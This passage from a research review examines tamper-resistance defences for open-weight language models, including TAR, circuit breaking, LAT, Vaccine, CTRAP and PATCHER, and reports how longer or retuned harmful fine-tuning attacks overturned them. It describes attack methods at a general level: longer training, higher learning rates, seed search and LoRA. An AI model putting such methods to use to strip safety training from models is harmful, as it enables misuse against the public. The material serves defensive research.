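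Working out exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of 64 updates would take a lot of computation, so TAR treats the attack's total change to the weights as fixed. If the attack moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.42, TAR computes which direction would make the model safer at 0.42, then moves the original 0.50 in that direction.

The choice of *L*ₐ mattered a great deal. An earlier method rewarded the model for giving the correct tokens a low probability after the attack. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the attacker's loss became very high for the first few steps but stayed low afterwards, so an attacker only had to continue training. They got better results by rewarding *entropy*, −Σ *p* log *p*, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. With four possible tokens, entropy reaches its maximum of about 1.39 when each has a probability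 of 0.25. Putting all the probability on one token gives an entropy of 0, so the model gets no reward for being confidently wrong. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually failed throughout the inner loop.

The test attacks ran for 500 steps by default, longer than the simulated ones. Averaged over 26 attacks, TAR's score on WMDP-Bio rose from 28.1% to 35.2%, while RMU's rose from 31.2% to 64.9%. But TAR lowered accuracy on unrelated MMLU subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%, and it was less reliable against LoRA and some learning rates not used in training.

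Averaging makes the defence look stronger than it is here, as it did in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment. If four of the 26 attacks had recovered all the knowledge and the other 22 none, the average would have been 34.6%, close to the reported figure.

Tamirisa and colleagues also tested whether models still refused harmful requests after fine-tuning, using five attacks on each model. Harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR, 72.5% against Llama-3-8B-Instruct with its ordinary refusal training, and 84.8% against the circuit-broken version of the same model, the highest rate of the five models compared. In this test, circuit breaking made the model no harder to corrupt than ordinary refusal training did, and possibly easier.

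### How TAR's results came apart

Later in 2024, Qi and colleagues attacked TAR again, along with RepNoise. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues explain in *A Few Steps Further* (2026) that changing the random seed, the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt template or the fine-tuning data was enough to overturn the original conclusions.

The random seed controls incidental details such as the order of the examples. An attacker can easily try ten seeds and keep the best result, so a defence that fails on one seed in ten has effectively failed. Tamirisa and colleagues averaged each attack over several seeds, which can hide such failures. TAR did well in the later benchmark by Che and colleagues, but the model tested could barely write fluent sentences.

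### Fifteen defences, four templates

Zloczower's team ran the attack for longer instead of varying its settings as Qi's team did. They first surveyed fifteen defences, twelve of them published since 2025, and found two broad strategies. *Anchoring* is meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. *Self-destruction* allows the learning but is meant to make it ruin the model's general ability, leaving the attacker with a useless model.

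They also found that the fifteen training losses follow four templates.

| Template | What the training does | Where the protection may end | Defences | Tested for 3,375 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | Keeps the model safe under bounded changes to its weights or activations | Beyond the bound | 6 | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning |
| Information removal | Makes activations on harmful text less useful | When training builds useful activations again | 1 | None |
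| Look-ahead | Simulates an attack and trains on the outcome | Beyond the simulated attack | 5 | Booster, CTRAP |
| Coupling trap | Ties harmful learning to a loss of general ability | When further training breaks the tie | 2 | SDD |

The remaining defence, KT-IPA, combines information removal with look-ahead. TAR and CTRAP both use look-ahead, but CTRAP aims to make the model self-destruct. It simulates one harmful fine-tuning step and trains the resulting model to answer ordinary prompts with a fixed error token.

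Each template assumes a limit on what the attacker will do, but nothing enforces that limit after release, so the attacker can train for longer.

### What 3,375 steps did

Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to each of four open-weight chat models with seven or eight billion parameters. They fine-tuned the defended models with LoRA on 9,000 pairs of harmful requests and answers for three epochs in batches of 8 (3,375 steps). They used three learning rates, which made 72 runs. All the runs tested refusal. The team adapted SAM-unlearning to refusal, although its developers had designed it to suppress WMDP-Bio knowledge.

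The model was more harmful at the end of all 72 runs than at release. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1, and in most runs it rose within the first pass through the data (1,125 steps).

The smallest rise was only 0.022, so the fact that every run got worse is only limited evidence against the defences. The comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, almost nothing remained of any early protection by the end of the attack. The six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one ended at 0.528.

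The results varied more on the other models, as these four runs at the highest learning rate show. General ability is the average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness at the end | General ability at release | General ability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
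| VAA on Zephyr | at most 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

Fine-tuning made the Llama-2 model defended with Vaccine both more harmful and more capable. The Zephyr model defended with CTRAP lost some ability, but far less than a model designed to self-destruct should. The general ability of the Qwen3 model defended with VAA fell to about the level of random guessing on four-option questions, so the attack produced a model of little use.

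VAA on Zephyr is the one real exception. VAA trains the model under small perturbations of its weights and puts more emphasis on the safety examples where it does worst. Harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at all three learning rates. But even before the attack, the defended model scored only 0.425 on general ability, compared with 0.664 for the original Zephyr. VAA wasn't as successful on the other three models, and each run used a single seed, so the result would need repeating before anyone relied on it.

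### Where circuit breaking and LAT fit

Neither circuit breaking nor LAT was among the six defences tested or the fifteen surveyed. LAT fits the robust-basin template well because its perturbations are bounded. The most similar defence tested is Vaccine, which perturbs activations while training the model on refusals. Vaccine's protection eroded, which is some evidence that LAT's would too, at least for refusal.

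Circuit breaking is closer to the information-removal template. RepNoise replaces useful activations on harmful text with something like noise, and circuit breaking rotates them away from their original direction. Unlike circuit breaking, though, information removal also directly rewards bad predictions on harmful text. Zloczower's team tested every template except information removal, so their 72 runs are at best indirect evidence about circuit breaking. CB+LAT would combine two templates, each with its own limit.

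Hossain and colleagues tested both defences in TamperBench, released in February 2026. They ran nine tampering attacks on 21 models, including versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had defended with circuit breaking, LAT or TAR. For every attack except one on the embeddings, they ran 40 trials with different settings and between 16 and 1,024 steps. They kept the most harmful result among the trials that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. This is a much harder test of a defence than averaging the results of fixed attacks.

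At least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on every model. After malicious attacks, the undefended Llama model refused about 10% of harmful requests, and the versions with circuit breaking and LAT refused roughly 9% to 13%.

Circuit breaking is meant to produce meaningless text rather than a refusal, so refusal rates can miss its effect. A circuit-broken model could refuse as rarely as the undefended one and still give less useful answers. But the worst-case scores account for answer quality, and circuit breaking didn't keep its model below 0.74 on those either. Hossain and colleagues also tested CRL, a newer defence that extends circuit breaking. Its average harmfulness under malicious attacks was 0.85, the same as the undefended model's.

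TAR again had better safety results, but its model was much less capable even before any attack. The model refused 38% of requests after malicious attacks, and its worst-case harmfulness was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. Its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was only about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Part of this gap arose because the model ignored the requested answer format, but a more forgiving grader raised its score only to 24%.

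Testing a defence only against a weak attack can be misleading. In a further experiment, Hossain's team tuned Booster, a look-ahead defence, against an attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, this lowered harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After a full-strength LoRA attack, however, every version of Booster and TAR in the experiment had a harmfulness of at least 0.82, no matter how carefully it had been tuned.

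A larger model was no harder to corrupt. In a preliminary test, LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples brought Llama-3-70B-Instruct, with no added defence, to 0.93. The 8B version had reached 0.83.

### Simulating longer attacks

If a look-ahead defence fails because its simulated attacks are too short, an obvious remedy is to lengthen them. This takes a lot of compute in TAR, which runs new simulated attacks for each update of the defence. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (June 2026) introduces PATCHER, a method that needs less compute.

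PATCHER fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. For the next 1,000 steps, it trains the original model to give safe answers both with and without δ added to its weights:

*L* = α*L*ₛ(θ + δ) + (1 − α)*L*ₛ(θ),

where *L*ₛ is the ordinary prediction loss on safe answers and α is 0.5. Then it runs a new attack. Fifteen rounds take 15 × 300 = 4,500 attack steps. A fresh 300-step attack for each of the 15,000 defence steps would take 4.5 million.

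The mathematical case for longer simulations concerns the error in the training signal when the simulated attack has *T*₁ steps and the real one has *T*₂. If the learning rate η is small and *T*₁ is no larger than *T*₂, the relative error is at most about

η[*M*₁*T*₂ + *M*₂*G*(*T*₂ − *T*₁)].

The constants *M*₁ and *M*₂ limit how fast the attacker's and defender's gradients can change, and *G* limits the ratio of their sizes. Lengthening the simulated attack reduces *T*₂ − *T*₁, which tightens the bound. But *M*₁*T*₂ keeps growing with the real attack, whatever the defender does, so the argument doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker who keeps fine-tuning. It also assumes that the defender simulates the attack with the attacker's data and learning rate.

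The bound can explain only part of the experimental results. Against a 2,000-step attack, lengthening the simulation from 50 to 300 steps reduces *T*₂ − *T*₁ by 13%, from 1,950 to 1,700. Yet measured robustness improved greatly over that range, then levelled off with longer simulations.

In the main test, the attacker fine-tuned all the weights for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples mixed with 800 mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of requests that Qwen2.5-1.5B fulfilled afterwards in each of three sets of harmful requests.

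| Defence | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0 | 38.8 | 58.6 |
| TAR | 91.2 | 79.6 | 93.5 |
| PATCHER | 18.2 | 18.1 | 26.5 |

This is the longest attack whose length the paper states, and PATCHER withstood it only partly. The attack was also mild for its length, since only about 1,600 of the 8,000 examples the model processed, in batches of 4, were harmful, compared with 27,000 harmful examples in each of Zloczower's runs. When the attacker raised the learning rate fivefold, PATCHER's average over the three sets rose to 64.4%, against 79.9% for ordinary safety training.

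The size of PATCHER's advantage also depends heavily on which language model judges the answers. The percentages above come from Qwen3-Max and average 51% for ordinary safety training and 21% for PATCHER. When four other models judged the same experiment, the averages were between 13.5% and 21.6% for ordinary training and between 10.2% and 16.9% for PATCHER. PATCHER did better under every judge, but under these four it reduced successful requests by only about a quarter, compared with well over half under Qwen3-Max.

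The experiments included LAT only in a comparison of prompt-based attacks and did not include circuit breaking. They also tested only refusal, so PATCHER's 2,000 steps can't be compared with the 10,000 steps of training on biology papers after which filtered models still did worse than an unfiltered one.

Resistance to fine-tuning may not be enough on its own. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that some of these defences, including TAR, also fail against attacks that involve no fine-tuning.

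### Moving the behaviour into a fresh network

All the defences so far keep the weights that learned the unwanted ability and try to make that ability hard to access. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, instead train new weights through *distillation*. They first apply ordinary unlearning to a model, the teacher, and then train a randomly initialised network, the student, to reproduce the teacher's outputs.

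The idea follows from Jain and colleagues' wrapper finding. The suppressed ability may still be in the teacher's weights, but the teacher's outputs mostly reflect the wrapper. The student trains only on those outputs, so it has little chance to learn the ability. Lee and colleagues found that a student trained this way relearned the suppressed ability more slowly than its teacher did.

Distillation therefore resembles data filtering more than circuit breaking, because the released weights were never trained directly on the subject. Both methods can still let some knowledge through. A filter misses some documents, and an unlearned teacher may still give correct facts slightly higher probabilities than false ones, which a student could pick up over millions of examples. Training a new network also takes far more compute than circuit breaking, although a developer could decide to distil a model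 after it is finished.

Lee and colleagues mainly tested small models against short attacks, with at most 500 million parameters and up to 500 fine-tuning steps. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models were about 14 times as large and faced attacks 20 times as long. TAR also looked strong against 500-step attacks, but no longer did when other researchers changed the seed and the data.
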